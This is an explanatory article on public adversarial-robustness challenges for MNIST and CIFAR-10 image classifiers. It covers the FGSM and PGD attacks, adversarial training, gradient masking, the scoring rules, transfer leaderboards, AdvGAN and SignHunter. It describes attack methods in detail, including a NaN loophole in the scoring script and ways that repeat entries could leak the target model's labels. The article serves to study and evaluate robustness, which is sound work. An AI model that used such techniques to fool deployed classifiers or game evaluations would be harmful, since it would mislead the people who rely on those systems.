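# Public challenges for adversarial attacks: the MNIST and CIFAR-10 robustness challenges and later black-box contests

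## What is an adversarial attack, and why hold a public challenge?

An adversarial attack is a procedure for slightly changing an input to a machine-learning model to make the model give a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Much of it uses two small public datasets: MNIST, which contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, ships and lorries. In 2017 Aleksander Mądry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained one classifier on each dataset to withstand attacks, kept the trained networks secret and invited anyone to try to fool them. Google Brain ran a larger contest the same year at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference,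 and others have followed.

The perturbation limit, ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attack may make to an image, and there are several ways to measure that change. If an attack alters a three-pixel image, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, by +0.3, −0.3 and +0.1, the L-infinity distance is 0.3, the largest change to any one pixel. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, about 0.44. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7. Both MIT challenges use L-infinity, with a limit of 0.3 on MNIST's scale of 0 to 1 and of 8 on CIFAR-10's scale of 0 to 255. An attacker may therefore change an MNIST pixel at 0.5 to any value from 0.2 to 0.8, and may change all 784 pixels at once.

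The limit is meant to keep the right answer fixed, so that a person would still read a 7 as a 7 after the attack. It must be fairly small, because an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can read, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Real attackers don't have to respect such a limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but they defend the limit because it makes robustness a well-defined quantity and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

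In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation of why small changes to an image can cause a classifier to make mistakes. They started with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel changes by ε in the direction that makes an error more likely, the total shifts by ε times the number of pixels times the average size of a weight. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with the number of pixels, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors got 99% of them wrong when each pixel could change by up to 0.25. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

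### Attack and defence as one problem

Mądry's group put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, 𝒟 the distribution that the images come from, and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. δ is a change to the image, and 𝒮 is the set of changes that the limit allows. In the inner part, the maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the loss largest. In the outer part, the defender chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images. If the defender could bring the whole expression close to zero, no allowed attack would work.

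Two attacks on the inner problem recur throughout the history of the challenges. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full limit in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α instead, recomputes the gradient at each new point, and after each step returns to the allowed region (the operation Π) if it has left it:

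$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

An FGSM step can be worked out by hand for a classifier with three input pixels, a, b and c. The classifier computes the score 2a − 3b + c and outputs "7" if it is positive and "3" if it is negative. The image (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) is a 7, and the classifier labels it correctly. Its score is 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which the logistic function converts to a 75% probability of "7". The gradient of the loss at this point is about (−0.50, +0.75, −0.25), so moving each pixel in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight raises the loss. FGSM with ε = 0.3 uses only the gradient's signs, (−, +, −), and changes each pixel by 0.3 to produce (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The new score is 0.6 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.7, so the classifier outputs "3".

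PGD with steps of 0.2 first reaches (0.4, 0.4, 0.3), where the score is −0.1. The next step would give (0.2, 0.6, 0.1), but each pixel would then be 0.4 from where it began, so the projection moves the result back to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the same point FGSM reached. For a linear score, the gradient never changes direction, so one big step is as good as many small ones. In a deep network the gradient does change direction, which is why PGD usually finds more damaging examples than FGSM. PGD also usually starts from a random point within the limit, so an attacker can run it again from a new start (a restart) and keep any success. In the MIT experiments, FGSM with a limit of 0.3 reduced an undefended MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

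### What the attacker gets to see

Both formulas need the gradient, and computing it requires the weights. An attack by someone who has the weights is called a white-box attack, and any other attack is called black-box, a term that covers quite different situations. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) sorted attacks by the information each one uses.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains their own model, called a surrogate, and runs a white-box attack on it without querying the target. The resulting images often fool the target too, because different networks trained on similar data tend to misclassify the same altered images. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and uses its outputs. If the target returns scores, say 75% for "7" and 25% for "3", the attacker can run a score-based attack, which estimates the gradient from how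 the scores move when the image is changed slightly, without access to the model's weights. If the target returns only its chosen label, the attack is decision-based. Brendel and his co-authors built a decision-based attack called the Boundary Attack. It starts from random noise that the model already misclassifies and moves gradually towards the original picture, rejecting any step that would make the model classify the image correctly. On CIFAR-10 it ended with changes about as small as those of the best gradient-based attacks, though attacks of this sort need far more queries.

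An attack can combine these categories. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers sent 800 queries to a digit classifier hosted by Amazon and trained a surrogate on the returned labels. They then used the surrogate to generate FGSM examples with a perturbation limit of 0.3, and Amazon's model misclassified 96% of them.

### Adversarial training and gradient masking

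Adversarial training is the defence behind both MIT models. During training, an attack alters each batch of images to fool the current network, which then trains on the altered images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut one MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry's group used PGD, with 40 steps per image on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, because they found that networks trained on FGSM with large perturbation limits resisted FGSM but not stronger attacks. The method has drawbacks besides the extra computation. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image, and the large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training.

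Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients become useless to an attacker but its adversarial examples remain. Suppose the three-pixel classifier above reported only a hard "7" or "3", with no probabilities. Its output would be flat almost everywhere, so the gradient would be zero and FGSM would not change any pixels. The image (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) would still fool it. Some defenders mask gradients deliberately, but training can also do it unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network trained against a one-step attack can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by bending the loss sharply around each image, so that the single step points in a harmless direction. The paper found the latter in a large photograph classifier. A one-step attack with full access to the classifier's weights caused 26.6% errors, while the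 same attack computed on a different, undefended network and transferred caused 36.3%. Knowing the weights should never make an attacker worse off, so such a result suggests that the gradients are misleading.

### Why robustness is hard to measure

Researchers would like to know a model's robust accuracy, the share of test images that no allowed perturbation can make it misclassify. With 256 grey levels and a limit of 0.3, every pixel of an MNIST image can take at least 77 values, so each digit has more than 10^1,400 permitted versions, far too many to check. More efficient methods don't solve the problem in general either. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench*, a later benchmark of defended models, that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it infeasible at scale.

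Researchers run an attack and report accuracy under attack, the share of attacked images that the model still gets right. This figure can overestimate robust accuracy but cannot underestimate it. If the model gets 40 of 100 attacked images wrong, its robust accuracy is at most 60%. It may be much lower, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of the other 60. In the paper that introduced Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, for example, the same network had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Mathematical certificates, which prove that no adversarial example exists near a given image, give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues report that this bound is often far below the true value, especially for networks not trained for certification.

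Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD finds examples close to the worst possible. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence, but they used PGD itself to look for what PGD might miss, and they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. They also wrote that one can never be certain a given attack finds the most harmful example.

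Estimating ordinary accuracy from a random sample of test images gives a figure that is as likely to be too high as too low, and more images make it better. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) stressed that, by contrast, measuring a model's risk against one attack never overestimates it, so a good score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. The researchers then attacked several published defences. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a 2017 defence for CIFAR-10, fell from 75% in the original evaluation to under 10%, while adversarial training stayed at roughly its reported 47%.

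In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference whose creators all claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. They described the underlying problem as an asymmetry, since an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists.

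Some of this was carelessness, but even a careful author is badly placed to test their own defence. Standard attacks were tuned on older defences and may fail on a new one for mundane technical reasons, and testing with the attack used in training only shows how well the model handles an attack it has already practised against. A new defence needs an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence by someone who knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to switch sides once the defence is finished and try as hard as they can to break it, which is a lot to ask of someone who has just spent months building it. Later defenders did take this advice, but Croce and colleagues report that new adaptive attacks still broke many of their defences. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compares evaluating a defence to proving a theorem, where a wrong proof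 is much easier to write than a right one.

### The case for outside attackers

A public challenge invites attacks from people who gain by succeeding. Mądry's group explained in the 2017 paper that they held theirs because outside attempts would measure the networks' robustness more accurately and might produce new attacks. On the challenge's page, *mnist challenge* (2017), they added that they wanted to clarify the state of the art on MNIST and hoped later work on defences would adopt the same format, so that results would be easier to reproduce and compare.

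Someone who proposes a new attack can't easily tell whether it is strong or whether they have badly implemented the defence they tested it on, and someone who proposes a defence can't tell whether it works or just hasn't faced the right attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the reason for the NIPS contest, in which independent teams wrote the attacks and the defences, and each side tried to win. The paper acknowledges that a contest is less conclusive than a theoretical proof, but calls it "a much better simulation of a real-life security scenario" than a test by the defence's own inventor. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, written by the organisers of a 2018 contest, draws a parallel with cryptography, where the real test of a design is also how well it withstands attacks aimed specifically at it.

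Like an author's own experiment, a contest gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and that bound is loose if the entrants are few, unskilled or unmotivated. The result also depends on what entrants are allowed to see. Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, Goodfellow and Kurakin, argue that an evaluation should assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence, because robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. The MIT challenges opened with the weights secret, so the accuracy the two networks kept in that phase was only an upper bound on what they would keep against an attacker who had the weights.

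## What did the MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges ask for, and how was an entry scored?

An entry to either challenge was a file containing all 10,000 test images of the dataset, each altered within the limit. The organisers ran the file through their secret network and counted the images that it still classified correctly. The entry with the lowest count ranked first on the leaderboard. The two challenges differed only in the network, the images and the limit.

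### The two networks

For MNIST, the organisers used a small, conventional network design from a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Two convolutional layers apply 32 and then 64 small learned filters, and after each layer a max-pooling step keeps only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block. A layer of 1,024 units then combines the results. The network is still 16 times as wide as the smallest one Mądry and colleagues tried, which had 2 and 4 filters and 64 units. They had found that resisting attacks takes more capacity than classifying clean images, because the network must give the right label to a region around each image.

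The CIFAR-10 network is a residual network, in which each unit adds its input to its output. This makes deep networks easier to train. The network has five residual units and a final fully connected layer, and it is ten times wider than the standard version.

Both networks trained against PGD from a random starting point. On MNIST, PGD took 40 steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by up to 0.4, more than the limit of 0.3 from its original value. On CIFAR-10, it took seven steps of 2, which can move a pixel by up to 14, more than the limit of 8. The group considered restarts unnecessary during training because each image gets a new starting point on every pass through the data.

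On a scale of 0 to 1, CIFAR-10's limit of 8 out of 255 is about 0.031, roughly a tenth of MNIST's 0.3. The larger limit works on MNIST because most pixels are close to black or white, so a digit stays legible when they change by 0.3. In both challenges, the limit for entrants was the same as the limit used in training. This matters most on MNIST, where the group found that accuracy dropped sharply once an attack could change pixels by slightly more than 0.3.

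### The accuracy to beat

Before anyone entered, Mądry's group had attacked networks of both designs, and most of the results are below. The "copy" is a second network that the group trained separately with the same method. The "undefended copy" has the same architecture but received only ordinary training.

| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
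| None | – | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | Target | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, same number of steps as in training | Target | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, strongest version tried | Target | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD on the CW loss | Target | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| FGSM | Copy | 96.8% | 67.0% |
| PGD, strongest version tried | Copy | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |
| PGD on the CW loss | Copy | 97.0% | 78.7% |
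| FGSM | Different architecture | 95.4% | – |
| FGSM | Undefended copy | – | 85.6% |
| PGD | Undefended copy | – | 86.0% |

The CW loss, which takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is an alternative to the usual cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy depends on the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The CW loss uses the raw class scores from which the network computes its probabilities, and compares the correct class with the best-scoring wrong one. In the organisers' sample attack, *pgd_attack.py*, the formula is

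$$L_{\text{CW}} = -\max\big(0,\ z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}} + 50\big)$$

where the z's are the two scores. If the correct class scores 12 and the best wrong class 5, the loss is −57. The attack raises it by closing the gap, and it keeps pushing after the label has changed, until the wrong class leads by 50.

Attackers did much worse without the network's weights. On CIFAR-10, the best white-box attack reduced accuracy to 45.8%, while the best transfer attack reduced it only to 64.2%, a difference of about 1,840 images. The choice of surrogate mattered even more. Examples computed on an undefended copy barely lowered accuracy from the 87.3% the network achieved on clean images. On MNIST, the most damaging transfer attack in the table was also the simplest, a single FGSM step computed on a different architecture. It did slightly better than PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts on a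 copy.

Entrants could use these figures as a rough guide, but the figures probably describe similar networks rather than the secret ones. FGSM makes no random choices, so it should give the same result every time someone runs it on the same network. But when the organisers ran it on the secret MNIST network after its release, the network's accuracy was 96.36%, compared with 95.6% in the paper.

### What entrants could see

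The organisers published the training code, the architecture and two trained networks for each dataset, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They withheld the secret network's weights and the random seed they used to train it.

The seed had to stay secret because anyone who had it and the code could have repeated the training and reproduced the secret network, or something very close to it. The seed determines the random starting weights and how the CIFAR-10 code shuffles the images. Even without it, an entrant could download a network with the same design as the target, trained on the same data against the same attack. The black-box phase therefore tested the networks against attackers with a better surrogate than most real attackers would have.

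Under this arrangement, the organisers could have switched to a tougher network when a good attack came in. To rule that out, they published a SHA-256 digest of each model file before they released the weights. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one weight produces a completely different number, and in 2017 nobody knew a practical way to make two files with the same digest. The MNIST digest begins 14eea09c and the CIFAR-10 digest begins 555be6e8.

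After the release, anyone could check the file against the digest published earlier. The MNIST download script, *fetch_model.py*, computes and prints the archive's digest, but users have to compare the two themselves. A match shows that the organisers had committed to this file in advance, but not that they had used it to score the entries. Entrants could test that by running their old files through the released network and comparing the results with the ones they had received.

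### Making and submitting an entry

An entrant attacked every image in the public test set, with access to the labels. For MNIST, the result was a table with 10,000 rows, one per image, and 784 columns, one per pixel. For CIFAR-10, it was an array of 10,000 images, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel.

The sample attack, an implementation of PGD, saved its results in the required format, so an entrant could run it on one of the downloaded networks and have a valid entry without writing any code. Such an entry would have added little, because the organisers had already run standard attacks of this kind and put the results on the leaderboard as reference points (seed entries).

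The entrant then emailed the file to the organisers, who ran a scoring script on it. Entrants had the same script and could try it out on a public network first. The CIFAR-10 version of *run_attack.py* makes three checks before it computes a score:

1. The array must have the right shape.
2. Every value must lie between 0 and 255.
3. No value may differ from the original by more than 8.

The last two checks allow an extra 0.0001 for rounding errors, which is far too little to help an attacker. The third check finds the largest change anywhere in the file. If one colour value in one image has moved by 8.1, the script prints the excess and stops without scoring the entry.

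The checks accept fractional colour values such as 131.4, although an ordinary image file stores each value as an integer from 0 to 255. Some valid entries may therefore contain adversarial examples that would change slightly, and perhaps stop working, if saved as ordinary image files.

The CIFAR-10 script also has a small flaw. It does not check for NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than a number comes out false, so the script would not flag a NaN pixel as above 255, below 0 or more than 8 away from the original, and a file full of them would pass. The MNIST version of *run_attack.py*, in a copy that one entrant kept, tests for NaN explicitly. The organisers had every file, so they could have spotted the trick anyway.

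If the file passed, the organisers replied with the overall accuracy and the network's label for each of the 10,000 images. A valid entry that beat all earlier ones went to the top of the leaderboard. The organisers could also list a weaker entry if its method was new. The leaderboards are therefore an incomplete record of what people tried, because an attack that was neither the best so far nor new might not be listed. The organisers encouraged entrants to disclose their methods but did not require it.

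### The score

The score is accuracy under attack:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{100\%}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i)=y_i\big]$$

Here x′ᵢ is the altered version of test image i, yᵢ is its correct label and f is the network. The bracket equals 1 if the network's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With 10,000 images, each one accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. The best black-box entry on MNIST reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%, or 9,276 correct answers and 724 errors.

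Some of the 724 errors would have occurred without an attack. The MNIST network in the paper misclassified about 120 of the clean test images. If the secret network was similar, submitting the unaltered test set would have scored about 98.8%, and the winning attack caused roughly 600 of the errors. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified many more clean images, about 1,270.

The top two entries on the later white-box MNIST board scored 88.00% and 88.04%, which means the first-place file fooled the network on four more images than the second-place file. All entrants attacked the same images and the same network, so this gap involves no sampling error.

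A four-image lead on one network is very weak evidence that an attack would also lead on new images or another network. If two attacks differ on 100 images, with one succeeding on 52 and the other on 48, their order could easily flip on 10,000 new handwritten digits. A new network could change the result even more. The two FGSM results on MNIST, 95.6% in the paper and 96.36% on the secret network, are about 76 images apart, although the attack was the same and the networks shared a design and a training method. For 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the corresponding difference is about 124 images.

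The formula also leaves out a good deal that would matter to a real attacker or defender:

- **Computing cost.** An attack that runs for a week on many processors gets the same credit as one that takes a minute, if they fool the network equally often.
- **Queries.** Once the weights were public, an attack could send the network any number of inputs without a penalty.
- **Visible distortion.** Moving all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 counts the same as moving one pixel by 0.01.
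- **Confidence.** A wrong answer counts as an error whether the network gives it a probability of 51% or 99.9%. A correct answer by the narrowest margin counts as a full success for the defence.

This is mostly reasonable for measuring robust accuracy, which doesn't depend on how hard an adversarial example is to find or what it looks like. The omissions matter more when someone uses the leaderboard to choose an attack, because it doesn't list running time, which may differ enormously between two methods with nearly the same score.

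### What a repeat entrant could learn

The rules described the black-box phase as a contest of transfer attacks, which by definition never query the target network. Only a person's first entry strictly fit that definition, because the response to it contained 10,000 of the secret network's predictions and the published rules did not limit how many times someone could enter.

The easiest way to exploit the replies was to merge entries. Suppose one file causes 600 errors and a second causes 500, with 300 images in common, so they score 94% and 95%. From the organisers' replies, the entrant knows which images in each file fooled the network, and can build a third file from the successful versions. Because the network always gives the same label to the same input, this file is certain to cause 800 errors and score 92%. Each further entry would act like another restart of the attack.

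An entrant could also have trained a surrogate model on the returned labels. The 2016 attack on Amazon's digit classifier needed only 800 queries to train one, and a single reply from the MIT group contained more than twelve times as many labels. Those labels would have been especially useful because many of the altered images would lie close to the points where the network's predicted label changes.

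Submitting entries was still a limited way to query the model. Each entry returned only one answer per test image, and each query had to stay within the perturbation limit around its test image. A decision-based method such as the Boundary Attack, which makes many queries per image, would have required thousands of emailed entries. The rules of the 2018 *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, by contrast, let attacks query the defended models.

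It's hard to tell whether anyone used the replies in this way, because the leaderboard doesn't show whether an entry was someone's first attempt or tenth. Florian Tramèr, who led the paper on ensemble adversarial training, is the only person with two entries on the black-box MNIST board. The board lists both as gradient attacks on surrogate models, which need no feedback.

### From launch to closure

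The organisers planned to keep each network secret for about two months. Both contests ran longer.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the first seed entries | 28 June 2017 | 12 July 2017 |
| End of black-box entries | 15 October 2017 | 10 December 2017 |
| Release of the secret weights | 19 October 2017 | 10 December 2017 |
| Start of the white-box leaderboard | 6 November 2017 | 10 December 2017 |
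| End of all entries | 3 May 2022 | No closing date announced |

On 14 September 2017 the organisers extended the MNIST contest by a month, citing increased interest. They had planned to release the CIFAR-10 weights on 15 September, but moved the deadline to 15 October when entrants asked for more time. They stopped accepting black-box entries eight weeks after the new deadline.

The white-box leaderboards kept the same file format and scoring script, but entrants could now run the script themselves on the released network, adjust the attack and email only their best file. A low accuracy in the black-box phase meant that examples built on one network were also misclassified by another, whereas in the white-box phase it meant that an attack with access to the network was good at searching the allowed region around each image.

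The MNIST challenge accepted white-box entries for four and a half years. The last entry on the leaderboard is dated 30 August 2021, and the organisers closed the challenge in May 2022. The CIFAR-10 challenge seems to have lapsed without a formal closing. OpenTrain's *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, a catalogue page that tracks code repositories, dates the last change to its official repository to 30 August 2021.

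## How far did attacks get without the model's weights?

Attackers without the weights used transfer attacks, built on surrogate models, to cut the secret MNIST network's accuracy to 92.76% and the secret CIFAR-10 network's to 63.39%. In both cases, accuracy fell a little over half as far as it did under later white-box attacks. After the contests closed, researchers also ran query attacks on the two networks and lowered accuracy much more, in one case with up to a million queries per image.

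### The transfer leaderboards

The MNIST leaderboard that Mądry and colleagues published has four outside entries and four seed entries, all from 2017:

| Attack | Surrogate | Entrant | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | Not stated | AdvGAN's creators | 25 September | 92.76% |
| PGD | Three adversarially trained copies | Florian Tramèr | 5 July | 93.54% |
| FGSM, CW loss | Different architecture | Florian Tramèr | 29 June | 94.36% |
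| FGSM, CW loss | Public undefended network | Seed entry | 28 June | 96.08% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | Public undefended network | Seed entry | 28 June | 96.81% |
| Gaussian filter on selected pixels | Public adversarially trained network | Anonymous | 27 August | 97.33% |
| FGSM, cross-entropy loss | Public adversarially trained network | Seed entry | 28 June | 97.66% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | Public adversarially trained network | Seed entry | 28 June | 97.79% |

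Tramèr beat every seed entry within a day, using a single FGSM step on a network of a different design. A week later he fooled the model on 82 more images, and AdvGAN eventually beat that result by 78. The weakest entry caused only 221 errors, about 100 more than the clean images probably would have.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues listed only their own four seed entries, all dated 12 July 2017:

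| Attack | Surrogate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | Public adversarially trained network | 63.39% |
| PGD, CW loss | Public adversarially trained network | 64.38% |
| FGSM, CW loss | Public adversarially trained network | 67.25% |
| FGSM, CW loss | Public undefended network | 85.23% |

No outsider seems to have beaten the two seed entries. In the 2018 conference version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues reported about fifteen submissions to the MNIST challenge, but none on CIFAR-10 that pushed accuracy below the 64% their own attack had reached. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) reproduces the top of the official board as it stood in February 2019, over a year after black-box entries had closed, and the same two seed entries still led.

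The organisers' attack was hard to beat because its surrogate was so similar to the target. An entrant could have attacked several such surrogates at once, as Tramèr did on MNIST, but that would have meant training several wide residual networks, each of which needs far more computing than the small MNIST network.

### Why the surrogate mattered so much

Mądry and colleagues tested six surrogates against a CIFAR-10 network of the same kind as the secret one. Three had the target's wide design and three had a narrow one, and each trained on clean images, FGSM examples or PGD examples. The target's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images. Under PGD examples from each surrogate, it was:

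| Surrogate's training | Narrow surrogate | Wide surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| FGSM examples | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| PGD examples | 72.1% | 64.2% |

Matching the target's training method mattered much more than matching its architecture. Examples from a surrogate with the same architecture but ordinary training caused about 130 more errors than the target made on clean images, compared with about 1,520 more for a surrogate with a different width but the same training method. Matching the training method also mattered when the target was undefended. PGD examples from an undefended copy cut an undefended wide target's accuracy to 0.0%, while examples from a PGD-trained network of the same design cut it only to 79.7%.

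A likely reason is that an ordinary classifier relies on faint patterns that a change of 8 out of 255 can reverse, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore them. An attack on an ordinary surrogate then puts most of its allowed change into patterns that the target ignores.

Even two networks with the same design and training don't share all their weaknesses. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues compared the gradients of separately trained networks on the same images. Two undefended networks had somewhat similar gradients, but the similarity was much weaker after adversarial training with FGSM. As an image moved towards its adversarial version, the loss on the second network also began to rise later and rose less.

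On the MNIST leaderboard, the undefended public network was a better surrogate than the adversarially trained one. This is puzzling because the adversarially trained network differed from the secret network only in its random starting weights, so it should have been close to ideal. The way these adversarially trained networks resist attacks may explain the result. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of the three compared single pixels with a threshold, outputting zero below it and a value that rises with the pixel's value above it.

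Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 then changes nothing, and the gradient for that pixel is also zero. FGSM and PGD therefore have no gradient to follow for many of the pixels on such a surrogate, and the gradients they do get depend on where that particular network's thresholds lie. An undefended surrogate has usable gradients for nearly every pixel.

Tramèr's best entry avoided this problem by attacking three adversarially trained copies at once. A change that fools all three is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. His attack caused 425 more errors than the organisers' PGD attack on a single network, although some of the difference may be due to other settings he didn't list, such as the number of steps.

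Taking more steps on one surrogate can even weaken an attack. In the group's MNIST tests with a different architecture as the surrogate, 40-step PGD left accuracy a point higher than FGSM did. PGD fits its changes more closely to the surrogate, and some of that fit doesn't carry over to another network. On CIFAR-10, where the perturbation limit is much smaller, the extra steps helped.

Later transfer attacks mostly try to avoid this overfitting. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) lists momentum, random changes to the input at each step and ensembles of surrogates among the usual techniques. It identifies the similarity between surrogate and target as the deciding factor in whether a transfer attack works.

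### How AdvGAN generates its examples

PGD solves a new optimisation problem for every image. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead trained a neural network to produce the changes directly. Its method, AdvGAN, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator takes a clean image x and outputs a change G(x), and the discriminator is trained to tell the altered images from real ones. The generator is also trained to fool a third network, whose weights stay fixed while the generator trains.

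The generator learns to minimise a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\max\big(0,\ \lVert G(x)\rVert_2 - c\big)$$

The first part is small when the altered image fools the third network, and the second is small when the discriminator classifies that image as real. The third part penalises any change whose L2 length exceeds a chosen bound c. The constants α and β set the relative weights of the parts. This bound differs from the challenge's limit, so Xiao and colleagues also kept every MNIST example within an L-infinity distance of 0.3.

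Once trained, the generator needs no gradients and makes each adversarial example in a single pass. It produced 1,000 examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an attack that optimises each image separately.

In a black-box attack, a surrogate network stands in for the target. Xiao and colleagues trained theirs to copy the target's answers in two ways. The simpler method queries the target on clean images only. The better one alternates between training the generator against the current surrogate and retraining the surrogate on the target's answers to the generator's altered images. Alternating raised the success rate from 30.7% to 93.4% against one undefended MNIST network, and from 10.3% to 78.5% against a CIFAR-10 network. A surrogate can agree with its target on clean images and still disagree on the altered ones, which the attack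 depends on.

The challenge didn't allow queries of this kind, apart from the labels in the organisers' replies, and Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they made their entry. They may have trained the generator against the public adversarially trained network, because they also report attacking that network directly. AdvGAN cut its accuracy to 88.93%, while PGD cut it only to 93.66%. If the same generator produced the entry, it fooled the secret network on about 380 fewer images than the public one.

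Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN does well against defences because its examples look more like real images. Removing the discriminator lowered the success rate on an undefended MNIST network from 98.3% to 91.1%, so the discriminator helps there, but this is only weak evidence about transfer. Another possible reason is that the generator has to learn one rule that works for thousands of images, so it may be less able than PGD to exploit a surrogate's peculiarities on each image.

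### How much of the weakness did transfer attacks find?

On MNIST, the best white-box entry caused 1,200 errors and AdvGAN caused 724. The network would probably have made about 120 errors on clean images, so the attacks added about 1,080 and 604, which means AdvGAN added about 56% as many errors as the best white-box entry. By the same calculation, Tramèr's three-copy attack added 49% as many and the best seed entry 25%.

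On CIFAR-10, the network made 3,661 errors under the best transfer attack and 5,529 (44.71% accuracy) under the best white-box attack listed by February 2019. Subtracting the roughly 1,270 errors it makes on clean images leaves 2,391 and 4,259, so the transfer attack again caused 56% as many errors as the white-box attack. The match with MNIST is probably a coincidence.

These shares depend on how good the white-box attacks are. When the black-box phase began, the strongest known attack on an MNIST network of this kind was the organisers' own, which cut accuracy to 89.3%. By that standard, AdvGAN would have found 64% of the weakness. Since there may be adversarial examples nobody has found, the true shares could be lower than 56%.

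### SignHunter: searching for the gradient's signs

A score-based attack can estimate a gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and recording how the loss changes, but this takes at least 784 queries for a single MNIST gradient and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. FGSM needs only the gradient's signs, so Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly built SignHunter, an attack that estimates only the signs.

Let q be a list of n guesses, one per pixel value, each +1 or −1. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the guessed direction, the loss changes at a rate of about

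$$\frac{L(x+\varepsilon q,\,y)-L(x,\,y)}{\varepsilon}\ \approx\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,g_i$$

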